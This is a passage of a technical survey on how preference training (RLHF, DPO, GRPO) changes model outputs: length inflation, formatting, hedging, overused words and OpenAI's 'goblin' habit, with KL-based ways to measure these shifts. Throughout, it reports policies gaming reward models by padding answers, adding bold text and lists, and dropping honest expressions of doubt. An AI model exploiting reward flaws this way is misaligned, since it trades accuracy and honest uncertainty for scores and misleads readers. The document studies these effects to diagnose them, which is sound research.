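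Other changes to PPO had similar effects. Rescaling the rewards by their running mean and spread cut the WebGPT length to 128 tokens, and leaving long answers out of the updates cut it to 127. These versions won 49% and 48% of comparisons against ordinary PPO, and neither result was a statistically significant difference. Answers could therefore be about 100 tokens shorter than the original 230 without noticeably changing the simulated judges' preferences. However, leaving out long answers made training fail on the other two datasets, and an explicit length penalty worked only on RLCD. In every successful run, answers were still longer than the SFT model's.

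### Where the reward model's preference comes from

The preference data favoured longer answers only mildly. The longer answer was preferred 56% of the time on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. Yet among eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between reward and length was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD.

Singhal and colleagues studied how a mild preference for longer answers became a strong one by tracking the reward model's confidence on each training pair over several epochs. They measured confidence as the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. It stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model learned little from them. In most of the pairs on which the model became confident, the preferred answer was the longer one. When the model was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. A small set of easy, length-biased examples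 seems to have strongly influenced the scores.

Balancing the data did not reliably fix this. They removed pairs until, for every size of length difference, the longer answer won as often as the shorter. The results differed sharply between datasets:

- On WebGPT, the reward model's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance, and they report no successful PPO run with it.
- On Stack, the correlation with length disappeared and accuracy fell from 70% to 62%. The resulting policy averaged 148 tokens, fewer than the SFT model's 203, and beat ordinary PPO in 57% of comparisons.
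- On RLCD, the correlation remained at 0.62. The policy was shorter than with ordinary PPO, at 82 tokens, but won only 44% of comparisons.

The Stack result shows that preference training can improve answers while shortening them, so the gain does not require longer answers. The RLCD result shows that a reward model can prefer longer answers even when long and short answers win equally often in its training data. It may have learned that preference from other features that occur in longer answers.

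Two other changes to the reward model had mixed results. One was to add training pairs in which an answer to the right question was preferred to an answer to a different question. This lowered the reward's correlation with length on every dataset without reducing accuracy, but the policy improved only on Stack, where its answers were as long as before. The other was to train only on low-confidence pairs, which reduced accuracy and did not improve the policy on any dataset.

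*Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) independently found the same correlation in 4,000 SFT answers scored by a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data. The paper treats length as a confounder. Annotators may favour longer answers, or longer answers may tend to be better, and in either case the reward model learns to use length as a shortcut.

In an appendix, Singhal and colleagues report a control that helps show whether the reward or PPO itself makes answers longer. They trained a reward model on harmlessness alone, and its scores had a correlation of about −0.3 with length. PPO with this reward did not lengthen answers once training had converged. If PPO lengthened answers by itself, they should have grown longer in this run too, unless the higher rewards for shorter answers cancelled the effect.

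### Length dependence in DPO

DPO also lengthens answers. In the experiments of Singhal and colleagues, it raised the mean length from 100 to 164 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 248 on Stack and from 59 to 68 on RLCD. *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that biased labels are only part of the cause, and that the loss itself depends on length.

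The loss depends on the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers:

margin = β · Σ (log-ratios of the chosen answer) − β · Σ (log-ratios of the rejected answer).

The two sums of log-ratios have different numbers of terms when the answers differ in length. For example, if the policy had raised every token's log-ratio to 0.01 in both answers, a 300-token chosen answer would sum to 3 nats and a 100-token rejected answer to 1 nat. With β = 0.1, the margin would be 0.2. If the lengths were swapped, it would be −0.2. Even with unbiased labels, the loss would treat the first pair as partly learned and the second as wrong, although the policy has not learned to tell good tokens from bad.

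Their correction, SamPO, draws a random sample of tokens from the longer answer, so that both sums have the same number of terms.

To test the argument, they took two subsets of 27,000 pairs from the UltraFeedback dataset. In one the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. They trained Tulu2-13B-SFT on each, and on the full dataset, and averaged its scores on five benchmarks:

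| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen answer always longer | 51.0 | 50.8 |
| Chosen answer always shorter | 40.6 | 49.7 |
| Full dataset | 52.0 | 52.8 |

When the chosen answers were shorter, ordinary DPO collapsed and SamPO recovered most of the loss. Both methods used the same labels, so the unequal sums must account for much of the collapse. The test is less informative about lengthening when labels are unbiased, because length predicts the label perfectly in both subsets. A subset in which the longer answer wins half the time would test that directly.

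The direction of the effect also depends on the sign of the log-ratios. If training has lowered them to −0.01 per token, the margins in the invented example reverse, and the longer chosen answer looks worse. More terms also don't guarantee a larger sum, because the reward determines the total at the optimum.

Lu and colleagues also argue that pairs with an overestimated margin contribute more to the update. A longer answer has more tokens for the gradient to change, but DPO gives less weight to pairs whose margin is already large, so the net effect on length has to be measured. It varies by model and dataset. DPO lengthened Tulu2-13B-SFT's answers from 262 tokens to between 372 and 382, while SamPO's averaged 339. Answers from Llama3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, stayed at about 420 tokens under DPO and fell to 375 under SamPO. On a summarisation dataset,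 SamPO's answers were longer, at 70 tokens against DPO's 54.

### Length effects in the RL loss

Lu and colleagues regard this dependence as a problem specific to DPO, because a reward model in RLHF gives each answer a single score. But the losses used in reinforcement learning also affect length. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) distinguishes length changes caused by the reward from those caused by the loss function, and gives GRPO as an example of a loss with a built-in length preference.

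*Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains how this can happen in PPO. The implementation it studies averages the loss over the tokens of a response, so a bad answer with more tokens has a smaller average loss. With common settings, PPO then favours longer responses when the reward is negative and shorter ones when it is positive. Many reward models give negative scores (SFT answers on WebGPT averaged −0.45, for example), so the effect could also occur in RLHF, although subtracting a baseline from the reward would change which answers it affects.

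*Ring-Zero* attributes the growth in response length early in training to a different loss, which counts every token equally and so gives long responses more weight. The paper tracked easy questions that the model had answered correctly on the first attempt, and found that those answers kept getting longer too.

Response length also depends on the training data, even when the loss stays the same. In *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization*, the same algorithm lengthened a vision-language model's responses when trained on a mixture of two datasets, but made them very short when trained on only one of the two. All of this evidence comes from training with checkable answers. The harmlessness control is more direct evidence for RLHF, and it suggests that the reward is the main cause.

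### Length growth in recent runs

The problem persists with newer models and reward models. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B using GRPO and a learned reward model, with thinking mode off. Both models' answers roughly doubled in length. Qwen3-8B's average answer on Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult user requests, grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens.

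Two other studies used the same reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and found much less growth in length. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained on 13,000 open-ended prompts and included thinking tokens in the length, along with the answer. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) trained directly from a base model with no KL penalty.

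| Study | Starting model | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Lou and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 1,139 | 2,374 |
| Li, Lou and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 1,171 | 2,343 |
| Weng and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | 3,792 | 4,207 |
| Weng and colleagues | GLM-4.7-Flash | 6,571 | 7,199 |
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen3-4B-Base | 668 | 400 to 729, depending on the run |

The reward model alone therefore does not determine how much answers grow. The studies also differ in their prompts, training algorithms, length limits and test questions, so the table cannot show which of these matters most. The change in the third study may be small partly because it started from a base model. Base models often keep writing after they have answered, which raises their average length and can hide an increase that a comparison with an SFT model would reveal.

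Longer answers brought real gains in some of these runs but not in others. Li, Lou and colleagues report that Qwen3-4B's Arena-Hard-Auto score, not corrected for length, rose from 66.6 to 85.8. On AlpacaEval, another set of user requests, its length-corrected win rate fell from 40.1% to 33.9% while its answers grew from 737 to 1,993 tokens. The 8B model improved on both, and a modified reward kept its answers at about their original length with no loss of score. In Yin and colleagues' chat run, the Arena-Hard win rate rose from 26.5% to 79.4%, and correcting for length and formatting lowered the final figure only to 77.0%.

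The KL penalty can't have done much to limit length in the runs where response length doubled. Li, Lou and colleagues used β = 0.001 and a cap of 4,096 tokens. If the reference model averages 1,171 tokens and is equally likely to stop at every token, the penalty no longer bounds length once an extra 1,000 tokens raise the reward by 0.0009, on a scale from 0 to 1. Even if real stopping behaviour made the required slope 100 times as steep, a gain of less than 0.1 per extra 1,000 tokens would be enough.

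Answers also grow when a language model replaces a learned reward model as the judge. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which trained with no effective KL penalty, mean response length rose from 1,900 tokens on legal questions and 2,400 on financial ones to about 4,900. Responses grew with every judge used for training on these questions, and the researchers could not tell whether the extra text was useful detail or padding.

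*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) scored answers against lists of criteria, most of which reward including a particular piece of information. Answers nearly tripled in length during training, from 2,086 characters to 5,778. Strong judges that used the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges that rated answers as a whole preferred the model from before training. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. The evidence linking these losses to length is correlational, because the study did not train a version with length held fixed.

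The timing of length growth can also help show how much of the gain comes from length. *MT-R1-Zero* (2025) trained a translation model to reason before translating. Without the KL penalty, response length first fell and then drifted upwards. Most of the improvement in translation quality came in the first 400 steps, before responses had grown much. Plotting quality and length against training steps in an RLHF run would show whether the best checkpoint comes before most of the lengthening.

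## Formatting, hedging and overused words

Counting tokens is enough to show that answers got longer, but attributing divergence to style requires classifying tokens as formatting, hedging or overused words, then adding up the per-token KL in each group. Most research on style instead counts how often a feature appears or records how a reward model scores it, and neither measures the feature's share of the total KL.

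### Tagging tokens by function

1. Write the tagging rules before looking at any KL values. Useful tags are list markers, bold markers, headings, exclamation marks, hedges, disclaimers and favoured words, plus one for everything else.
2. Give each token exactly one tag, and decide in advance which tag wins when two apply.
3. Sum the full-vocabulary per-token KL for each tag over the policy's own responses, with the SFT model as the reference.
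4. Report each tag's share of the tokens beside its share of the KL.

*Semifactual Credit-Augmented Policy Optimization* (2026) sorts 870,586 response tokens into eight non-overlapping categories, in a table that others could copy. It identifies reflection markers with a list of 16 entries and discourse connectives with a list of 80, and counts a word on both lists as a reflection marker. For each category, the table gives the share of tokens, the mean of a token-level quantity called drift, and the ratio of that mean to the overall mean. Multiplying the token share by the ratio gives the category's share of total drift, and the same calculation works for KL.

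An invented answer of 300 tokens, with a total divergence of 4 nats, shows how far the two shares can differ:

| Tag | Tokens | Share of tokens | KL in nats | Share of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First token of the answer | 1 | 0.3% | 2.40 | 60% |
| List markers | 10 | 3.3% | 0.60 | 15% |
| Bold markers | 20 | 6.7% | 0.30 | 7.5% |
| Favoured words | 3 | 1.0% | 0.15 | 3.8% |
| Everything else | 266 | 88.7% | 0.55 | 13.8% |

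There are twenty times as many bold markers as openings, but together they carry an eighth of the KL. Once a label has opened in bold, both models assign a probability near 1 to the bold closing, and after two list items with bold labels they both assign a high probability to a third. The opening has no such context. Qi, Qiu and colleagues found high KL in the first tokens when they compared a DPO model with its SFT checkpoint. They did not tag tokens by function, but their result suggests that openings probably have high KL in real comparisons too.

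A tag's total can also hide large differences between its tokens. Of the 0.60 nats on list markers, the first marker might account for 0.51 and the other nine for 0.01 each. *Sparse but Critical* found a similar spread for the word "the", so the largest values for each tag are worth reporting along with the sum.

### Divergence that the tags miss

Tags apply to tokens that the policy wrote, so they can't register a habit that it dropped. Suppose the reference model opens 30% of its factual answers with a hedge such as "I think", and the policy does so in only 3%. If nothing else has changed, the KL at the first position is

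0.03 · log(0.03/0.30) + 0.97 · log(0.97/0.70) = 0.25 nats.

In 97% of the policy's answers, that position holds an ordinary word, so nearly all of the 0.25 nats counts as "everything else", even though the change is entirely in hedging.

Tagging the vocabulary instead of the text solves this for single tokens. At a given position, let P(c) be the total probability that the policy gives to tokens with tag c, and Q(c) the reference model's total. Then

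per-token KL = Σ_c P(c) · log(P(c)/Q(c)) + Σ_c P(c) · KL_c,

where KL_c is the divergence between the two models' choices among tokens with tag c. The first sum is the cost of choosing a different kind of token, and the second is the cost of choosing a different token of the same kind. The earlier split between stopping and continuing is a special case.

A disclaimer can take up a whole sentence, and an opening can commit the policy to a list long before the first marker appears. For features like these, it is easier to work with complete responses. If a share a of the policy's responses has some feature, and a share b of the reference model's, then

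KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≥ a · log(a/b) + (1 − a) · log((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

A rise in lists from 20% to 65% of answers requires a KL divergence of at least 0.47 nats, wherever in the text the divergence occurs. A researcher with samples from both models can calculate this minimum from how often a feature appears in each. The minimums for different features cannot be added together if the features tend to occur together, as bold and lists do.

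Published averages by token type are rare. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) compares DPO-trained versions of Mistral-7B with the reference model and lists the tokens whose probabilities fell most, which tagging the policy's output would miss. A small portion of tokens had very different probabilities under the trained and reference models. That portion grew as the KL constraint weakened, and so did the difference for the stop token. The paper also reports that DPO lowered token probabilities in general. The average log-ratio can be negative only on text that the policy did not write, so these averages can't be used as shares of the total KL divergence.

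### Which formats reward models prefer

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, measured what reward models and language-model judges think of formatting. They collected answers from seven chat models, picked those with a certain feature, such as bold type, and removed only that feature. Each feature had 200 such pairs. A judge with no preference would choose the formatted version half the time. The table shows how often each one chose it, with ties counted as half:

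| Judge or reward model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Affirmative opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5% | 75.8% | 86.8% | 80.5% | 88.8% |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3% | 88.8% | 97.3% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Pairwise-model-Llama-3-8B | 97.0% | 93.5% | 70.5% | 64.3% | 47.8% |
| FsfairX | 95.5% | 68.5% | 15.0% | 28.5% | 59.5% |
| OffsetBias-RM | 77.5% | 84.0% | 28.0% | 38.0% | 30.5% |
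| ArmoRM | 98.0% | 50.5% | 55.0% | 34.5% | 28.5% |
| Zephyr (DPO log-ratio) | 37.5% | 50.0% | 26.5% | 72.0% | 21.0% |

Six of the seven reward models strongly favor bold, and none clearly penalizes lists. Their preferences differ on emojis and exclamation marks. Skywork-Critic chose the version with emojis 97% of the time, while FsfairX chose it 15% of the time. Since reward models have no general preference for exclamation marks, explaining a policy's use of them requires testing the reward model that trained it.

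The last row comes closest to measuring divergence in this study. Zephyr is a DPO model, and its score is the log-ratio to its reference model. This was higher for the bold version in only 37.5% of pairs. But other models wrote these answers, so the row does not give Zephyr's KL on its own text.

A win rate also shows the direction of a preference but not its size. If a reward model gave every answer with bold text an extra 0.001, those answers would win 100% of these comparisons, but the policy would hardly change. At the optimum, the log-ratio changes by the reward gap divided by β, so the mean gap is the number to report.

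The evidence about people is weaker than the evidence about models, because no human judges saw the matched pairs. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues instead counted features in existing preference data. They conclude that people and GPT-4 both prefer bold, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, that GPT-4's preference is usually stronger, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links. In a dataset of votes by chatbot users, 18.5% of preferred answers contained an exclamation mark, against 15.8% of the others. The preferred answers were also longer, at 192 words against 160, and length alone could account for the difference because a longer answer has more room for an exclamation mark.

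Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida (2026), in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention*, split RewardBench, a set of answer pairs in which the better answer is known, by whether the better answer had more or less of a feature. The reward model FsfairX picked the better answer 90.8% of the time when it had more exclamation marks and 71.1% when it had fewer. For paragraph breaks, the figures were 93.2% and 75.6%. A much larger reward model, with 70 billion parameters, still had a gap for exclamation marks, with 97.9% and 90.7%.

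FsfairX preferred the version without exclamation marks in most of the matched pairs, so a preference for them probably doesn't explain these gaps. The gaps more likely come from features that accompany exclamation marks, such as length or a chatty tone, or from harder pairs in one group. The split by bold type is even less informative. Every reward model scored either 66.67% or 100% on the pairs where the better answer had less bold, which suggests that this group had only three pairs.

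### How far policies amplify formatting

A small amount of data can create a strong preference. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues removed every answer with bold or lists from a set of preference pairs and trained a reward model on the rest. It chose lists in 51% of matched pairs and bold in 57.5%. They then mixed in pairs that differed only in format, with the formatted answer marked as preferred:

| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses lists |
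|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

The dataset has about 71,600 pairs, so 0.14% is only 100. The added pairs came from the same procedure as the test pairs, so the preference was probably easier to detect than one learned from ordinary data.

They then trained policies with these reward models and measured the share of answers with bold or lists. Llama-3-8B-Instruct already used both heavily, and DPO increased them with every reward model, including the one trained without any formatted answers. That reward model gave almost equal scores to answers with and without lists when the content was the same, so a direct preference for lists is an unlikely cause. It may have given higher scores to something that often comes with lists, such as length or clearer organisation. Singhal and colleagues' balanced data similarly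 left a preference for length.

Starting from an SFT model with less formatting, online training produced more bold text and lists than one round of DPO on a fixed set. This was true of both PPO and three rounds of DPO on fresh samples. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration, because a policy that keeps sampling can keep finding what the reward model scores highly.

Another possible explanation is the KL penalty. The online DPO runs replaced the reference model after each round, and three rounds with a moving reference have the same optimum as one round with β divided by three. In the bullets-and-prose example with β = 1, one round raises bullets from 20% to 40% of answers, while three rounds raise them to 83%. The final divergence from the original reference is 0.93 nats, but the divergence logged in the third round, measured from that round's reference, would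 be only 0.085 nats. The PPO runs started with a KL coefficient of 0.01, against 0.1 for DPO. The two coefficients apply to different reward scales, so they are not directly comparable, but the penalty may well have constrained the PPO policy less.

These results are frequencies, and the study reports no KL for formatting. It still helps separate the stages of training because its online runs started from an SFT model.

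Lambert's *Beyond “Just Style”* also compares the training stages, using two answers to the question of what RLHF is. The SFT version of Tülu 3 70B writes four paragraphs of plain prose. The version after DPO writes two introductory paragraphs, then a numbered list of five techniques and sections on applications and challenges, with 15 phrases in bold. The answer got longer even though the DPO method included a correction for length. In this example, the formatting clearly appeared with preference training, but one prompt isn't enough to establish how often that happens.

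Lambert argues that changes like these are valuable because style affects how well people take in information and whether they enjoy using a model. He attributes Llama 3's high scores in public voting partly to a livelier and more succinct style. But Zhang, Xiong and colleagues show two cases in which GPT-4 preferred answer B to answer A, then switched to A after it gained bold type, or bold type and a list. In one case, B's mathematics was slightly more rigorous, so formatting can outweigh something more important in the score even when it helps the reader.

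### Safety disclaimers

Chat models warn and disclaim more than base models, but they express less doubt about facts. Both habits are called "hedging", so the tags should separate them. A word list will not always be enough, because "may" gives a warning in "this may be dangerous" but expresses doubt in "the capital may be Nouakchott".

The evidence on disclaimers comes mostly from comparisons of chat models with base models. Lin and colleagues found "must point out" and "Remember" among the shifted words, but SFT alone also shifted some cautious words. Isolating what RLHF added would require a count at the SFT checkpoint. They measured shifts by a word's rank under the base model, which gives neither its frequency nor a KL divergence.

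Adding a habit usually increases KL more than dropping one. If the reference model adds a certain disclaimer to 0.1% of its answers and the policy adds it to 30%, the minimum KL is 1.46 nats. If the policy instead reduces a hedge from 30% of answers to 0.1%, the minimum is 0.35 nats, and removing the hedge altogether raises that only to 0.36. A policy can therefore stop expressing doubt with little increase in the KL shown in the training log.

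### Doubt about facts

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied how models express confidence in words. They put 284 multiple-choice questions to nine models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families. Only 5% of answers expressed certainty or doubt with an ordinary prompt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for it. Across the prompts, 20% of answers contained confident phrasing and 14% contained doubtful phrasing. Only 53% of the confident answers were correct.

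To find where this began, they compared base, SFT and RLHF versions of GPT-3. The base and SFT models expressed doubt more often than confidence, while the RLHF model expressed confidence more often. The comparison counts phrases and doesn't measure KL divergence, but if the RLHF model was trained from that SFT model, RLHF caused the reversal.

They also scored common phrasings with a public reward model from the OpenAssistant project, using questions about capital cities:

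| Phrasing | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| Plain statement | 4.03 |
| Confident, as in "I'm certain it's" | 0.82 |
| Doubtful, as in "I think it's" | −1.86 |

The reward falls by 3.21 from plain to confident phrasing and by another 2.68 from confident to doubtful. The reward model thus penalises any comment on certainty, and doubt most of all. With β = 0.1 and no rescaling of the rewards, the total drop of 5.89 would shift the optimal log-ratio by 59 nats, which would eliminate expressions of doubt. But this is one small reward model, tested on one kind of question, and the study's GPT and Llama models were trained without it.

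In the preference data used to train this reward model, doubtful phrasing appeared in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones, and confident phrasing appeared in 2.95% and 2.72%. Annotators therefore slightly disfavoured doubt, but they did not favour confidence. As with length, the reward model has a strong preference where the data show only a slight one, although percentages of texts and reward scores are not on the same scale.

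The annotators' preference for confident answers may be partly sensible. In the multiple-choice test, hedged answers were correct 32% of the time, compared with 53% for confident ones. If the preference data are similar, annotators who chose the more accurate answer would often have rejected the hedged one. The capital-city test avoids this problem by varying only the phrasing.

Dropping the hedge can also determine whether a reader checks a wrong answer, even though the few missing tokens add little to the KL. In a trivia game, participants relied on plain statements almost 90% of the time, about as often as on confident ones. When an answer contained a doubtful phrase, about 90% of participants chose to look it up.

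More recent work suggests that the direction depends on what the reward measures. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains models to caption images with a reward based on comparing the claims in two captions. When a judge looks for wrong claims, a model can avoid making them by being vague. The reward therefore includes a penalty for hedging. Captions are allowed a certain number of phrases such as "possibly", "appears" and "might be", with more allowed in longer captions, and the reward is multiplied by exp(−0.1) for each one above the allowance. One excess hedge reduces the reward by about 10%, and five reduce it by 39%. The designers took the risk seriously enough to add this penalty, but that doesn't show how much a policy would hedge without it.

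Li, Yang and colleagues found that "perhaps" and "maybe" are among the words on which reasoning and ordinary models commonly disagree. These words mostly appear in a model's working, as it considers alternatives, and the final answer can still be unhedged. Zhou and colleagues tested models from 2023, before reasoning training was common, so a repeat of their count should treat the working and the final answer separately.

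### "Delve" and similar words

After ChatGPT's release, readers noticed words like "delve" and "intricate" appearing much more often in scientific abstracts. *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (Juzek and Ward, 2024) identifies 21 such words. Their frequency in PubMed abstracts rose significantly between 2020 and 2024, the rise has no obvious explanation (unlike that of "omicron"), and ChatGPT-3.5 uses them more than human authors do.

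Juzek and Ward looked for the cause and found no sign that the words were especially common in likely training data. They also found no support for a popular theory that the words came from the varieties of English that annotators speak, such as Nigerian English. A comparison of Llama 2 models suggested that the cause was fine-tuning. On a measure of how hard a text is for a model to predict, human and ChatGPT abstracts scored almost the same with the base model, at 1.616 and 1.633. With the chat model they scored 1.051 and 0.886, so ChatGPT's abstracts were noticeably more predictable. However, this difference can't be tied to the 21 words specifically, because ChatGPT's abstracts differ from human ones in other ways too. It also can't be tied to RLHF alone, because the chat model had gone through both SFT and RLHF.

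An experiment with raters in India was inconclusive. Overall, they showed no significant preference between abstracts with and without the words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without the words, perhaps because some of them had already learned to associate "delve" with AI.

In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) tried to link overuse to preference training more directly. They gave the first halves of 9,853 abstracts from 2020 to Llama 3.2-3B Base and its Instruct version, had both models continue the text, and compared how often each word appeared. The Instruct model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and all but one of them more often than the human authors had.

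Their ranking is by percentage increase, and a ranking by KL would look different. If a rare word becomes m times as frequent, from a rate of q per word of text, the cost per word of text is approximately

q · (m log m − m + 1).

Applying this to some of their figures gives the following:

| Word | Base, per million words | Instruct, per million words | Increase | KL over 200 words, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
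| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 0.035 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 0.069 |
| underscore | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 0.060 |
| secondly | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% | 0.039 |

"Secondly" adds slightly more KL divergence than "nuanced", despite an increase one-fifth the size. All four add little. The 84-fold rise in "nuanced" adds about a hundredth as much divergence as the opening token in the earlier 200-token example. The calculation is only a rough guide because it assumes that the base model would use these words as rarely in the Instruct model's text as in its own. Even so, it explains how overused words can irritate readers yet barely change the KL total.

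Juzek and Ward next tested whether people prefer text with these words. They generated 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts, scored each version by its overused words, and chose 30 pairs with similar lengths but very different scores. They left out versions with the best-known AI words, such as "delve". They recruited 400 participants from the Global South, where AI companies often hire annotators. Ninety percent were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After excluding careless participants, they had 4,039 ratings from 213 participants. These participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time.

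Even such a slight preference could have a large effect. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a 52.4% preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.096. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy would multiply the reference model's odds of producing the wordier version rather than the other by 2.6. With β = 0.01, it would multiply them by about 15,000.

It is less certain that the preference exists. The significance test behind the 52.4% treats all ratings as independent, though each person gave up to 20. Juzek and Ward also fitted a model that allows for differences between people and between pairs, and they report its estimate of 0.524 as highly significant. But that test compares the estimate with zero instead of 0.5. The published figures imply a standard error of about 0.016, so the estimate is only 1.5 standard errors above 0.5, short of the usual threshold for significance.

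Participants seem to have disliked "nuanced", even though it was the word with the largest increase. They chose the wordier version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward suggest that the word had become conspicuous, as "delve" had, but they looked at this split only after seeing the data.

Comparing Base with Instruct doesn't show which stage of training causes the overuse, since Instruct had SFT as well as DPO. Juzek and Ward argue that instruction tuning is not known to cause overuse, but repeating the count on a model family with a public SFT checkpoint would be better evidence. Their raters are also a substitute for the annotators whose choices Meta has not published.

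### The goblins in GPT-5

A developer can examine the rewards directly. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how its models began mentioning goblins and gremlins in metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%. Users who chose the "Nerdy" personality received 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as other users.

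OpenAI took outputs from RL training and compared those that contained these words with outputs for the same task that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creatures higher in 76.2% of the datasets. This links the habit to a particular reward more directly than comparing released models could, although the outputs could differ in other ways, such as how playful they are.

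OpenAI applied the reward only with the Nerdy prompt, but the habit also spread to responses without it, where mentions rose by nearly the same proportion as training went on. The word's log-ratio was therefore similar in both settings. The word would still add far less KL per response outside the Nerdy setting, because it was so much rarer there. The change could easily be missed in a KL audit on ordinary prompts.

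Some outputs from RL then became SFT data for later models. OpenAI found many examples with "goblin" and "gremlin" in the SFT data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, and the habit grew again in that model even though it never had the Nerdy personality. An SFT model trained on such data already has the habit before its own RL begins. If that model serves as the reference, the divergence on "goblin" will be small, and RLHF will appear to have had little effect on the word. Comparing word frequencies with an earlier generation of models, or with human writing, would reveal the overuse.

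OpenAI removed the reward signal and filtered creature words from the training data, but GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. OpenAI added an instruction against mentioning goblins to the prompt for that model's coding tool.

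## Testing whether a shift follows a reward-model flaw

OpenAI traced the goblins to one reward signal by comparing the scores of outputs with and without the creature words. That comparison explains why a model picked up a habit, but not whether people would have wanted it. Deciding that takes two questions about a feature, asked with the content of the answer held fixed:

1. Does the reward model give an answer a higher score for having the feature?
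2. Do careful human judges prefer the answer that has it?

Content is fixed when both versions make the same claims with equal accuracy. Careful judges read both versions in full, have time to check them, and don't know which one the reward model prefers.

| Reward model | Careful judges | What this says about divergence on the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Scores it higher | Prefer it | It buys something people want, though perhaps too much of it |
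| Scores it higher | Do not prefer it | It follows a reward-model flaw |
| Does not score it higher | Prefer it | The gain is real, but a by-product of something else |
| Does not score it higher | Do not prefer it | The cause is a feature that comes with it, the loss function or the optimiser |

The last two rows matter because policies can shift on features that their reward doesn't favour. In formatting experiments by Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, DPO increased the use of lists even with a reward model that scored matched answers with and without lists almost equally.

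Penalizing something people value, such as an honest "I think", is also a reward-model flaw. It is easy to miss in the KL total, because the total rises very little when the policy stops producing the valued behavior.

### Features that usually carry quality

It is hard to test whether a shift toward longer answers follows a reward-model flaw. Longer answers often contain more correct information, so holding content fixed removes the main reason to want them. Judges who see no value in padding may still like the policy's longer answers.

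A third version of the answer helps. Suppose the SFT model makes four correct points in 100 tokens, and the policy makes six in 200. An editor condenses the policy's answer to 140 tokens without losing a point. The reward model gives the three versions these scores:

| Version | Points | Tokens | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT answer | 4 | 100 | 0.0 |
| Condensed policy answer | 6 | 140 | 0.4 |
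| Policy answer | 6 | 200 | 1.0 |

In the long answer, the two extra points and the 40 tokens they need add 0.4 to the reward, and 60 tokens of padding add 0.6. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy raises the log-probability ratio of the long answer to the SFT answer by 10 nats, 6 of them because of the padding. If judges prefer the condensed answer, which leaves out the padding, to the SFT answer and see no difference between the condensed and long answers, then 60% of the reward gain comes from a reward-model flaw.

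Judges would probably prefer the policy's answer to the SFT answer, so that comparison alone would have missed the flaw. Comparing the long and condensed versions exposes the flaw but doesn't measure the policy's real gain over the SFT answer.

### Building the pairs

A short program can remove features that consist of markup, such as bold type, without changing any words. Most features are harder to remove. For example, deleting the bullets from a list leaves fragments that need joining into sentences, so researchers usually ask a language model to rewrite the answer without the feature and change nothing else.

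A model asked to change one attribute of an answer usually changes something else too. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-4o nearly always corrected typing errors while changing an answer's sentiment. The paper also had GPT-4o rewrite answers and then reverse the change. This should have returned the rewards to their original distribution, but the distribution shifted.

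Their solution is to rewrite every answer twice and compare the first rewrite with the second, leaving out the original. Both texts have then been through the rewriter, so its habits affect both. In an invented case, bullets are worth 0.3 to the reward model and corrected typing errors 0.5:

| Original text, with typing errors | Original | First rewrite | Second rewrite | Bullets minus prose, original against first | Bullets minus prose, first against second |
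|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose | 0.0 | 0.8 (bullets) | 0.5 (prose) | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Bullets | 0.3 | 0.5 (prose) | 0.8 (bullets) | −0.2 | 0.3 |

A single rewrite gives 0.8 or −0.2, depending on the kind of answer it starts from, and only the double rewrite gives the right figure in both cases.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method is unbiased under two conditions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and they must add to the reward independently of the feature. The first condition fails if, for example, the rewriter drops details when it turns prose into a list but doesn't restore them when it turns the list back into prose.

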